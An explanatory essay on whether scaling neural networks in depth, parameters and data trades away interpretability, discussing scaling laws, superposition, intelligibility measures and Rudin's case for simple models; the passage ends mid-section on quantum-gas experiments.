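# Whether Deeper Networks and Bigger Datasets Trade Away Interpretability

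## Depth, parameters, data and what it means to interpret a model

Deep learning is a method of building predictive models from many simple numerical steps arranged in layers. An automatic training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines what each step does. Image classifiers, language models and a growing number of scientific tools use the method. Since about 2012, researchers have improved it largely by adding layers, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and training data. The resulting models are accurate but hard to interpret. Someone can print out every number in a model and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Critics blame the increase in scale, and some argue that it also reduces scientific understanding.

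"Deeper" and "bigger" mean different things. People use "interpretability" in several senses, but it generally means how far a person can correctly work out how a model arrives at its outputs, and opacity is the lack of it.

### What a network computes

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another list, such as a score for each possible label. It does so one layer at a time. Each unit in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In symbols, a layer turns its input h into σ(Wh + b), where W is the table of weights, b the list of biases and σ the nonlinear function. Without σ, a stack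 of layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't.

Depth is the number of layers that a network applies in sequence. Width is the number of units, or dimensions, in a layer. The parameters are the weights and biases, which training adjusts step by step to reduce the model's error on a set of examples called the training data. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights and a thousand biases. Adding a second such layer doubles the number of parameters, and doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples it. Adding training data doesn't change the number of parameters. Researchers use "scale" to mean parameter count, amount of data and computation together.

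### How the habit of enlarging arose

The usual starting point is AlexNet, the image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million parameters in eight layers, and they trained it on more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the right label 18.9 percent of the time, considerably better than any earlier system. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) trace the move away from explicit rules and towards large black-box models to AlexNet's success.

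Three years later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) at Microsoft Research asked in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* whether learning better networks was as easy as stacking more layers. They found that a plain 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one (28.5 percent against 27.9). It also did worse on the images it had trained on, so memorising the training set could not explain the result. This was surprising because the deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and let its extra layers pass their input through unchanged. The team introduced shortcuts that add the input of each small block of layers to the block's output, so that the layers only have to learn a correction. The shortcuts cut the 34-layer network's error to 25.0 percent without adding any parameters. The team then went up to 152 layers and won that year's ImageNet competition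 with a combination of these networks, known as ResNets.

ResNet is the standard example of going deeper, but its 152-layer version has about as many parameters as AlexNet, with 19 times the depth. The documentation of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, lists 60.2 million parameters for that version. Adding layers also didn't always improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with only 50,000 training examples, a 110-layer ResNet had a test error of 6.4 percent and a 1,202-layer one had 7.9 percent. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed the higher error to overfitting, because the larger network was probably too big for so little data.

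When the field turned to language, researchers began to improve models mainly by adding parameters and data. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its parameters, data or computation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) presented the best-known early ones. The team trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). With ample data, the loss L fell with the number of parameters N as L = (Nc/N)^0.076, where Nc is a fitted constant, so each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent. The team advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger.

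Developers mostly followed that advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion, yet both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a new law to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the error that even a perfect model of the text would make, the second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too few training tokens, D. The fit implied that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The earlier team had used one training schedule for all its models and read off losses partway through, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be and biased its advice towards larger models. To test the new law, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute as Gopher to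 train Chinchilla, a model a quarter as large, on more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent.

| Model | Year | Layers | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 60 million | over 1 million images |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 152 | 60 million | over 1 million images |
| Gopher | 2021 | 80 | 280 billion | 300 billion tokens |
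| Chinchilla | 2022 | 80 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens |

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model has reason to train a smaller one for longer, since each answer then costs less.

The numbers have kept growing since then. In *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that Mistral had published the weights of a model nearly 17,000 times the size of AlexNet. By the 2022 estimates, a conventional model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens of text.

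In language models, apparently little of the gain came from depth. Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape of their transformers while holding the parameter count, approximated as 12 × layers × width², roughly fixed. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, fell far from the trend. Gopher and Chinchilla have the same depth, and nearly all the difference in their size is due to Chinchilla being half as wide.

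Shape may matter more than the 2020 result suggests, though the evidence here doesn't favour greater depth. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters and a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. The deeper model's loss was 0.12 nats (the unit of loss) higher. Its slightly lower parameter count cannot explain the gap, since under the 2020 law that difference would change the loss by only about half a percent. The claim that deeper networks are harder to interpret therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that bigger ones are, because a network can be deeper without being bigger, and vice versa.

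### Four things called interpretability

The most demanding test is simulation by hand, in which a person takes an input and the model's parameters and works through every step to the output in a reasonable time. A short scoring rule passes this test, but AlexNet fails because it requires too much arithmetic for a person to do, as would a two-layer network of the same size.

Explaining a single output requires much less. A bank customer may want to know which facts led to a refusal, and a radiologist may want to know which part of a scan caused the model to flag it. Researchers usually answer with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. A saliency map, for instance, estimates how sensitive an image classifier's output is to each pixel. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, points out that such methods indicate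 which inputs mattered but not how the network used them. Different methods can also give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some explanations barely change when the model's parameters do. This last problem is serious because an explanation that stays the same when the model changes can hardly explain the model.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network between input and output. Researchers look for the properties the network represents and the parts of the network that act on them. Their description can be at a higher level than individual multiplications, but it must hold up when they alter the network and observe the effects.

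Scientists often interpret a model to learn about the world it describes, and the model itself interests them only as a means to that. Rowan and Doostan distinguish predicting from understanding. An engineer can have an accurate model of a loaded column, for example, and not necessarily know why the column buckles. They examine methods such as SINDy, which searches data for a governing equation made of a few terms from a prepared list, and find that its users rarely define the interpretability they claim for it. Some mean that the equation is short (sparsity), others that a reader can easily foresee how the model behaves over a wide range of inputs (transparency), and a few that the terms correspond to known physical processes (mechanism). Rowan and Doostan argue for mechanism, but accept that if understanding a result means tying it to known mechanisms, it is doubtful that a discovery can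 be both interpretable and truly new.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction among its activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input. "The text is in French" or "there is a curve here" might be features. Researchers have not settled on an exact definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards calling a feature any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the feature should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

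A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one identifiable task. In language models, researchers have found pairs of attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that together help a model pick up patterns from its prompt. Researchers can check a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching off parts of the network to see what each contributes. Nobody could simulate these models by hand, but a person can still understand part of one. The proposed circuit may be incomplete, because other parts of the network can contribute to the same behaviour.

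Neurons in large language models rarely seem to represent just one feature each, which makes the search for features harder. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

Elhage and colleagues showed how this can happen with a very small network. It compresses five numbers, each representing one feature, into two and learns to restore the original five. Its formula is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The table W, with two rows and five columns, turns the input x into two hidden numbers. Wᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns swapped, expands them back to five, and b adds a bias to each, for a total of 15 parameters. Each column of W is an arrow in a plane, and its direction represents one feature. Training penalises errors on some features more heavily than on others, so the features differ in importance.

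A plane has room for only two arrows at right angles. When all five features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 percent it kept all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Rarity matters because features that are active at the same time can interfere with each other. Suppose five features are represented by arrows of length one, 72 degrees apart, and one feature is on at strength 1. Before the biases and the ReLU, the readout is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the two on the far side. The ReLU turns the negative values into zero. A bias of −0.31 removes the false readings on the neighbours but also lowers the true reading to 0.69, though longer arrows can make up the loss. If two features that are not neighbours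 are on at strength 1, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, only the absent feature remains in the output.

Such a mistake requires at least two features to be active at once. If each is present a tenth of the time, this happens in about 8 percent of inputs, and the gain from storing all five outweighs the damage. If each is present a fifth of the time, the figure rises to 26 percent. The ReLU is essential because a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. A wider layer would let the arrows spread farther apart.

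The result is confusing for anyone reading the network unit by unit, because in the pentagon each of the two hidden numbers responds to at least four of the five features. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons are common in real networks, but that does not prove that superposition causes them. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has as many neurons as features. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy result would carry over to real networks.

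The same 15-parameter network can pass one test of interpretability and fail another. Anyone with a pocket calculator can simulate it and trace each output to the inputs behind it, and its features are the columns of W. But the inputs are random numbers, so studying the network can't reveal anything about the world. Rowan and Doostan describe a similar case, a study that applied SINDy to variables that another network had compressed from a physical system's data. The researchers called the resulting equations interpretable without indicating how anyone could interpret the variables in them. A reader could work through such an equation by hand and still not know what physical quantity it describes.

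## The case that scale costs scientific understanding

Critics who think that large models are bad for science usually rely on three claims:

1. Larger models predict better.
2. Larger models are harder to understand.
3. A model that nobody understands contributes less to science.

If all three are true, a field that keeps choosing its most accurate model will keep choosing models that its researchers learn less from. This is the strongest form of the argument because its proponents can accept that large models succeed. It would still fail if simple models predicted as well, if researchers learned to read large ones, or if scientists could learn from a model without understanding it. Some critics also object to collecting data indiscriminately, whatever model the data are used for.

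In *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, Ratti and López-Rubio defend the whole argument for molecular biology. They discuss PARADIGM, an algorithm whose models become more accurate as they include more biological entities and interactions. They argue that a model eventually has so many parts that biologists can't construct an explanation from it. Each variable in these models stands for something a biologist can name, so a model can become too large to explain even when every part is readable.

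Ross King, whose team built the robot scientist Adam, accepts much of the argument but does not oppose neural networks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a cycle in which larger datasets, larger models and more computation improve performance. King calls the interpretation of networks with billions of parameters an unsolved problem, and considers prediction necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. He adds that nobody knows whether networks lead because of something intrinsic to them or because they have received far more research effort, data, hardware and money than other methods.

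In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) of Google DeepMind accepts that scale improves performance but doubts that size explains why networks are opaque, since brains and large collections of molecules are complex too. Nguyen argues that networks are hard to understand mainly because they learn features with no ready interpretation, whereas molecules have formulae and electrons have mass and spin. Nguyen suggests that scale can still harm understanding by giving developers less reason to look for explanations. Improving a model used to require a better algorithm, and therefore some insight into the problem, but developers can now often improve one by adding data and computation. This is plausible, but Nguyen offers no measurements of how researchers' priorities have changed.

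### Counting constants

To test whether larger models are harder to understand, one needs a measure of understanding. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, propose one that they call Galilean intelligibility. They start from an idea of the philosopher Henk de Regt: a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Their formula is

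I = 1 − N_E/N_O

N_O is the number of variables that stand for something in the world, such as force or mass. N_E is the number of empirical constants, whose values come from measurement or from fitting the theory to data. Mathematical constants such as π don't count. A theory with no empirical constants gets the highest possible score, 1, and there is no lower limit. The reasoning is that scientists learn little from a statement with many fitted constants and few variables beyond a statistical association between one thing and another.

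Newton's law of gravitation, F = GMm/r², relates four variables: the force, the two masses and the distance between them. It has one empirical constant, G, so its score is 1 − 1/4, or 3/4. Einstein's E = mc² has two variables and one constant, the speed of light, so its score is 1 − 1/2, or 1/2.

For a neural network, Kaiser and colleagues count each table of weights as one constant, however many numbers it contains, and each list of biases as another. A simple network with N_h hidden layers (the layers between input and output) has N_h + 1 of each, so N_E = 2(N_h + 1). If the network relates two variables, its score is 1 − 2(N_h + 1)/2 = −N_h, so a network with ten hidden layers scores −10.

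Their main example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. They count the sequence as one variable and the structure as another. John Jumper, who led the system's development, told them that it has about 2,000 hidden layers. AlphaFold 2 is much more complicated than the simple network in the formula, so they use the number of layers as a rough stand-in for the number of constants, which gives a score of about −2,000.

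There is a good reason to count layers separately. The rules of the measure require anyone using it to merge constants wherever algebra allows. Two layers with no nonlinear function between them would merge completely:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side has only one table and one list. A nonlinear function between the layers prevents this merger, so the layer count does measure how many steps can't be simplified.

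Scoring a network's interpretability as minus its number of layers ignores everything else about its size. Gopher and Chinchilla both have 80 layers and would get the same score, although Gopher has four times as many parameters. The two transformers that Kaplan and colleagues compared, with 6 and 48 layers, would score −6 and −48 despite having about the same number of parameters and nearly the same loss. If the measure were right, developers of language models could recover most of the intelligibility they had lost to depth, with almost no loss of accuracy, by making their models shallow and wide, but nobody has shown that a person would understand the 6-layer model any better.

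Regardless of its width, a network with a single hidden layer scores −1 on the formula, within the range that Kaiser and colleagues call highly intelligible. Yet mathematicians have proved that such a network can approximate virtually any function if it has enough units. The Spalart–Allmaras model, an equation of a line or two that engineers use to estimate turbulence, has four variables and eight empirical constants, so the formula also gives it −1 (the published table lists −2). A single-layer network with a billion hidden units would thus get the same intelligibility score as this equation.

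The score also rises with the number of variables. A ten-layer network relating 22 variables would score 0, the same as the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, a formula for word frequencies with two variables and two fitted constants. Kaiser and colleagues warn against adding irrelevant variables, but their reason is that training would suffer.

They present the measure as a heuristic and advise readers to ignore any difference that would disappear if either count changed by one. The measure does separate physical laws from very deep networks, but it can't be evidence that depth reduces understanding. They built the formula on the assumption that every added layer does so, and they didn't test whether people find low-scoring models harder to understand.

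Kaiser and colleagues would prefer AI systems that produce mathematical theories. They don't recommend shallower networks, which they expect would often be less accurate. They see no need to understand the inside of a machine that produces a theory, just as scientists don't have to submit measurements of their brain activity when they publish one. On that view, an opaque system could contribute a great deal to science as long as its output were intelligible.

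### How much a scientist has to assume

Scorzato (2024) argues in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that a high score on test data isn't enough to establish how far to trust a model, because future data may differ from past data. Infinitely many models fit any given set of observations, but their predictions about future data differ. Every estimate of a model's error therefore rests on assumptions that the data can't fully justify. Scientists can at least keep those assumptions few and examine them.

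Scorzato counts as an assumption anything a person would need to reproduce the model's predictions. For a physical theory, the assumptions are some equations, the values of their constants and the background science behind the measurements. For logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a list of features, the list of features is enough, because the data and a fixed rule determine the best coefficients. Ideally, a deep network would need only its architecture and a description of the kind of data it trained on, but its predictions can also depend on the random starting values of its parameters and on details of training. Researchers have found no simple rules for which details matter, so Scorzato concludes that all the starting parameters and the training data count as assumptions.

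One could object that the length of such a list depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a network distinguishes cats from dogs, and someone describes each picture by one number, the network's own score for "dog". The model shrinks to a single rule: answer "dog" if the number is above one half. Scorzato replies that this number isn't measurable. A change to a picture too small for any viewer to notice can move the network's score from almost certainly a cat to almost certainly a dog. Since nobody can read the score off the picture, the calculation that produces it has to stay on the list, with all its parameters.

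Scorzato argues that a long list of assumptions makes a model's reliability harder to judge in three ways. If nobody can review the assumptions, it is hard even to state what is being assessed. It is also hard to identify the rival models needed to judge a prediction's uncertainty, because a complex model has countless variants that are no more complex than it is. The third problem is that progress becomes harder. When a simple model fails, the failure points to an assumption that needs replacing. Developers can adjust a network until it passes the test it failed, but they may not know what they have made worse. This problem matters most for scientific understanding because it affects how scientists get from one theory to a better one.

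Scorzato defines interpretability as the simplicity of a model's assumptions, so complex models are less interpretable by definition. This leaves open whether someone could find a much shorter description of what a large network does, and Scorzato accepts that this may be possible. Scaling laws are a partial example, and Nguyen counts them among the few theories of deep learning that extrapolate well. But they predict only a model's average loss, not its answer to a particular question, and someone who relies on that answer needs to know how likely it is to be wrong.

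Scorzato doesn't conclude that scientists should reject deep networks. Scientists can use simplicity to choose only between models that fit the evidence equally well, and often no simple model applies to the same range of cases. Scorzato also agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that a model's reliability matters less when scientists can check its suggestions independently.

### Symbols, parameters and unnamed patterns

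The equation for a mass bouncing on a spring with friction is x″ + γx′ + ω²x = 0, where x is the mass's position, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration, γ reflects the friction, and ω sets the frequency of the bouncing. A physicist who wants to see the effect of more friction knows to increase γ. King calls mathematics, logic and probability explicit languages because one can state what a symbol means apart from any particular calculation. A neural network's knowledge is implicit. Its developers decide what the inputs and outputs mean, but an individual weight in the network generally has no simple scientific meaning.

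King's contrast helps explain why accurate prediction might not be enough. A network may predict well because it has captured a real cause, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accident of its training data. Scientists may be unable to tell which as long as new data resemble the training data. An explicit theory lets them work out what should happen under different conditions and test whether it does.

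Explicit equations don't always explain anything, though. Johann Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen was accurate, but physicists couldn't explain it until they had quantum mechanics. It was still useful in the meantime because it gave them a precise pattern to explain. Researchers can also build explicit knowledge into a network. NequIP, a model of the forces between atoms, has the symmetries of three-dimensional space built in, and it needed far fewer training examples than many earlier methods.

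Scientists may not know how training and the successive layers of a successful network produce its outputs. They may also not know which pattern in the data its success depends on. Progress on one question doesn't guarantee progress on the other.

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby tracked how much information each layer of a neural network carried about the input and the correct output during training. The layers first gained information about the output and then lost information about the input. Later work found that this pattern depends on the choice of nonlinear function. The result also has no bearing on the physical world, because the inputs were arbitrary patterns of points.

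In 2018, Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek investigated which physical quantities a neural network relied on, without examining its weights. The network had to pick out simulated particle collisions that involved a hypothetical new particle. They adjusted the data so that one quantity no longer carried any information, then checked how much performance fell. For one version of the particle, removing the information about its mass destroyed the network's ability to recognise it. For another, the network kept some ability until they also removed the information about a quantity related to the angles of the outgoing particles.

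They could do this because they already had a list of quantities to try. Scientists exploring an area without an adequate theory may have no such list. Suppose an unsupervised network, one that learns from data without labels, flags an unexpected group of events in such an area. Physicists might confirm that the events are real but lack the concepts to explain them. This can also happen without neural networks. When physicists discovered the muon, a particle that no theory required, Isidor Rabi asked "Who ordered that?" But those physicists could at least describe what they had measured, whereas physicists using a network might not know which pattern in the data distinguished the events.

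This is a warning about what could happen, since researchers already understood the data in the particle-physics examples. The risk also depends less on a network's size than on whether anyone has a name for what the network has learned. Depth may still matter. In 2014, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson compared deep networks with shallower methods on simulated collisions. The shallower methods did much better when physicists gave them derived quantities, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. The deep networks did well from basic measurements alone and gained only a little from the derived quantities. They were more accurate, but they also reduced the need for physicists to write down which quantities they thought were important.

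### The comparison with weather and climate simulations

Scientists already rely on calculations that nobody can follow. A weather simulation performs at least millions of operations to turn today's measurements into a forecast, too many for any meteorologist to repeat by hand. It may therefore seem unfair to criticise neural networks for being hard to follow.

Scorzato agrees that requiring a step-by-step understanding would be unreasonable, because most of the best scientific theories would fail that test too. For Scorzato, scientists need to understand the assumptions that determine the steps. In a simulation, a few equations determine the steps, and scientists know that details such as the particular random numbers used don't affect the conclusions. A simulation can therefore involve an enormous calculation and still rest on a few assumptions. Kaiser and colleagues likewise separate intelligibility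 from computational difficulty. They give a perfect score of 1 to one form of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, although working out a turbulent flow from them can take a vast amount of computation.

The order of work also differs. People who build a simulation start with an account of the atmosphere and use it to calculate what instruments should record, while people who train a network start with the records and have to connect the result to such an account afterwards.

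Real simulations are less tidy than this suggests. Rounding errors made an early simulation of the global atmosphere unstable, and modellers fixed it by assuming that kinetic energy is conserved, although they knew that real air loses some of it as heat. Large climate models combine many smaller models that their builders have adjusted to one another, which can make it hard to tell which part produced a result. Simulations therefore differ from neural networks only in degree, but the difference is still large. Each of the eight constants in the Spalart–Allmaras model has a known place in an equation, and modellers can replace a bad assumption once they have traced it.

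The weather-forecasting networks Pangu-Weather and GraphCast learned from historical records of the atmosphere. King reports that they equal or beat leading conventional single-forecast systems on many measures of medium-range forecasting, and that they run much faster. A forecaster who switches to one of them gains speed and often accuracy, but gives up the conventional system's explicit equations.

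As a compromise, NeuralGCM keeps the equations for large-scale movements of air and uses a network for processes too small for the simulation to represent directly. Conventional models already rely on rough approximations for those processes, so replacing the approximations with a network probably sacrifices less understanding than replacing the equations with a network that has just as many parameters.

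## The case that simpler models often predict as well

People who argue that scale trades away interpretability assume that larger models predict better. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a prominent critic of that assumption. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that people must give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. If Rudin is right, researchers who choose an opaque model often gain no accuracy by doing so.

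### The trade-off that Rudin disputes

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* that accurate prediction generally requires complicated methods. For example, he gave single decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions that anyone can follow, an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He advised finding an accurate model first and then extracting information from it.

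DARPA, the US military's research agency, presented the same trade-off as a chart in a 2016 call for research proposals on explainable AI. The chart put deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the other. Rudin points out that it wasn't based on any data and that its axes had no units. The result of a real comparison would also depend on which algorithms were compared. Rudin thinks it would be unfair to compare a 2018 neural network with CART, a method for building decision trees that dates from 1984. CART picks one question at a time and doesn't revisit earlier ones, whereas newer algorithms search for the best tree as a whole. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that CART rarely finds a tree whose accuracy is close to the best possible. Breiman's B may therefore partly reflect the algorithms of the time.

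Rudin also objects that such charts assume a fixed dataset, but analysts can often improve their data after seeing how a model uses it. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The team gained more by studying its models and finding errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The most accurate models it found used a small number of meaningful variables. Interpretability improved accuracy here because people acted on what they learned from the models, and a benchmark with fixed data can't measure that benefit.

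### Why a simple and accurate model may exist

Rudin's theoretical argument is about Rashomon sets. A Rashomon set consists of all the models in a chosen class whose error is within a small margin of the best. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters describe the same crime in conflicting ways. Breiman borrowed it for datasets that many different models fit about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a formal definition, which in slightly different notation is

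R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

F is the class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and ε is the margin.

Rudin and colleagues explain why a large Rashomon set is likely to contain simple models. They assume that every complex model in the class has a simple model within a distance δ of it, where nearby models make similar predictions. They then imagine packing the Rashomon set with non-overlapping balls of radius δ. Each ball contains a simple model, because one lies within δ of its centre. That model is also accurate, because the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set. A set with room for ten balls must therefore contain at least ten simple, accurate models.

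An invented example shows how this works and why noise matters. Suppose a lender gives applicants risk scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Everyone who scores above 0.537 defaults and everyone else repays. The class F contains every rule of the form "predict default above t". A rule's error is the share of applicants between its cut-off and the true one, |t − 0.537|. Call a rule simple if its cut-off has one decimal place, so every rule is within 0.05 of a simple one. With a margin ε of 0.02, the Rashomon set runs from 0.517 to 0.557 and contains no simple rule. The nearest simple rule, with a cut-off of 0.5, misclassifies 3.7 percent of applicants, while the best rule makes no errors.

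Now suppose that chance events, such as illness or an unexpected inheritance, reverse 30 percent of the outcomes at random. Even the best rule is now wrong 30 percent of the time. A rule that used to be wrong on a share e of applicants now has an expected error of

0.3(1 − e) + 0.7e = 0.3 + 0.4e

The noise shrinks every gap between rules to 40 percent of its original size. The simple rule is now 1.5 percentage points worse than the best one, and the Rashomon set has grown to span 0.487 to 0.587, which includes 0.5. The set has room for exactly one ball of radius 0.05, so it would contain a simple rule even if the true cut-off were different. If chance reversed 40 percent of outcomes, the set would contain two simple rules, 0.5 and 0.6.

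However, the simple rule never quite matches the best one. With a million applicants, a gap of 1.5 percentage points means about 15,000 more wrong predictions. Whether the two rules count as equally accurate depends on how large a gap someone is willing to accept.

Noise can also lead analysts to choose simpler models, as *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova et al., 2023) explains. When outcomes are partly random, a flexible model can fit the noise in its training data and then do badly on new cases. An analyst who notices this will switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction of the models is usually close to the best. Semenova's group measured this fraction, called the Rashomon ratio, for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the models became more complex. With much more training data, the noise would average out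 and the analyst would have less reason to simplify. But the gaps in the loan example would stay small however much data the lender had.

Semenova and colleagues had earlier found a related pattern in all 52 datasets they downloaded from a public repository. As they allowed deeper trees or more complicated polynomials, the error of the best model fell at first and then levelled off, while the fraction of good models shrank. Beyond that point, extra complexity barely reduced the error, even on the training data.

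### Evidence from loans and criminal justice

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black-box model that predicted default from 23 facts about each borrower's credit history, and then to explain the model. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin and colleagues later compared several methods on the same data, including boosted trees and an additive risk model. Boosted trees, like random forests, combine many decision trees, but each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The additive risk model computes a few smaller scores, each from related facts such as missed payments, and combines them into one.

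| Model | Test accuracy on the FICO data |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |

Each model's accuracy varied by about two points between test samples, and the differences between models were mostly no larger than that, so their exact order means little. But the network clearly had no advantage. A single decision tree with seven endpoints also reached about 72 percent accuracy, and an algorithm found it in 8.1 seconds. All these models were wrong about more than a quarter of borrowers, which fits the theory that simple models do well when outcomes are hard to predict.

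Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin's group produced a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

A short list of rules predicts arrest for people who match any rule and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct alarms and of false alarms. The short list is also easier to use correctly because it needs fewer entries. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

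This example is weak evidence about deep learning, though, because experts designed COMPAS without using a standard machine-learning algorithm. COMPAS is opaque because the company keeps it secret, and Rudin says its documentation suggests the model would be interpretable if published. The comparison does show that a long questionnaire can add very little predictive accuracy beyond a person's age and criminal record.

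Simple models can be hard to find. The algorithm behind the three rules, CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, so its designers proved theorems that let it rule out most of them. CORELS found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. Rudin accepts that interpretable models often take more computation and expertise to build, but argues that the extra effort is worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences.

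### Pretrained models for tables

Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have collected "hard" tables on which algorithms perform differently. Models that have already trained on many other tables pose a newer challenge to the case that simpler models often predict as well.

The best known is TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues described its second version in *Nature* in January 2025. A user gives it a table with known answers and the rows to predict, and it makes its predictions without adjusting its parameters further. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it was more accurate on average than boosted trees that the team had spent hours tuning. In November 2025 the company Prior Labs released TabPFN-2.5, which handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. The company reported that it led TabArena,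 a public benchmark for tables, and clearly outperformed tuned tree-based methods.

These results weaken the general claim that complex models have no advantage on tables. A flexible model trained on one small table can easily fit chance patterns, but a pretrained model starts with what it learned from millions of other tables. An average over many datasets can hide cases with no gain, and no model can predict truly random outcomes, so the results don't show that a pretrained model would do much better on a noisy problem like FICO's.

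Rudin and colleagues recommend that analysts first measure how well a black box performs and then try to match it with a modern interpretable method. This advice still works if the black box is TabPFN. Analysts who follow it also learn how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by using an interpretable model on that problem.

### Physicists' features against a network's own

In *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, Spielman and Zwolak (2026) compared an interpretable model with neural networks on experimental images of Bose–Einstein condensates, clouds of atoms so cold that a single wave can describe them. A soliton is a wave that keeps its shape as it travels, and in these clouds it appears as a dark stripe. The models had to tell ordinary solitons from partial ones, which cross only part of the cloud, and from vortices, which can look very similar.

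The interpretable model didn't work from the images directly. For the top and bottom of each cloud, the researchers fitted a curve shaped like a Mexican hat to the dip in density. The model used numbers from this fit, such as the dip's depth, width and position. It was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a score for each type of wave by adding separate contributions:

score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

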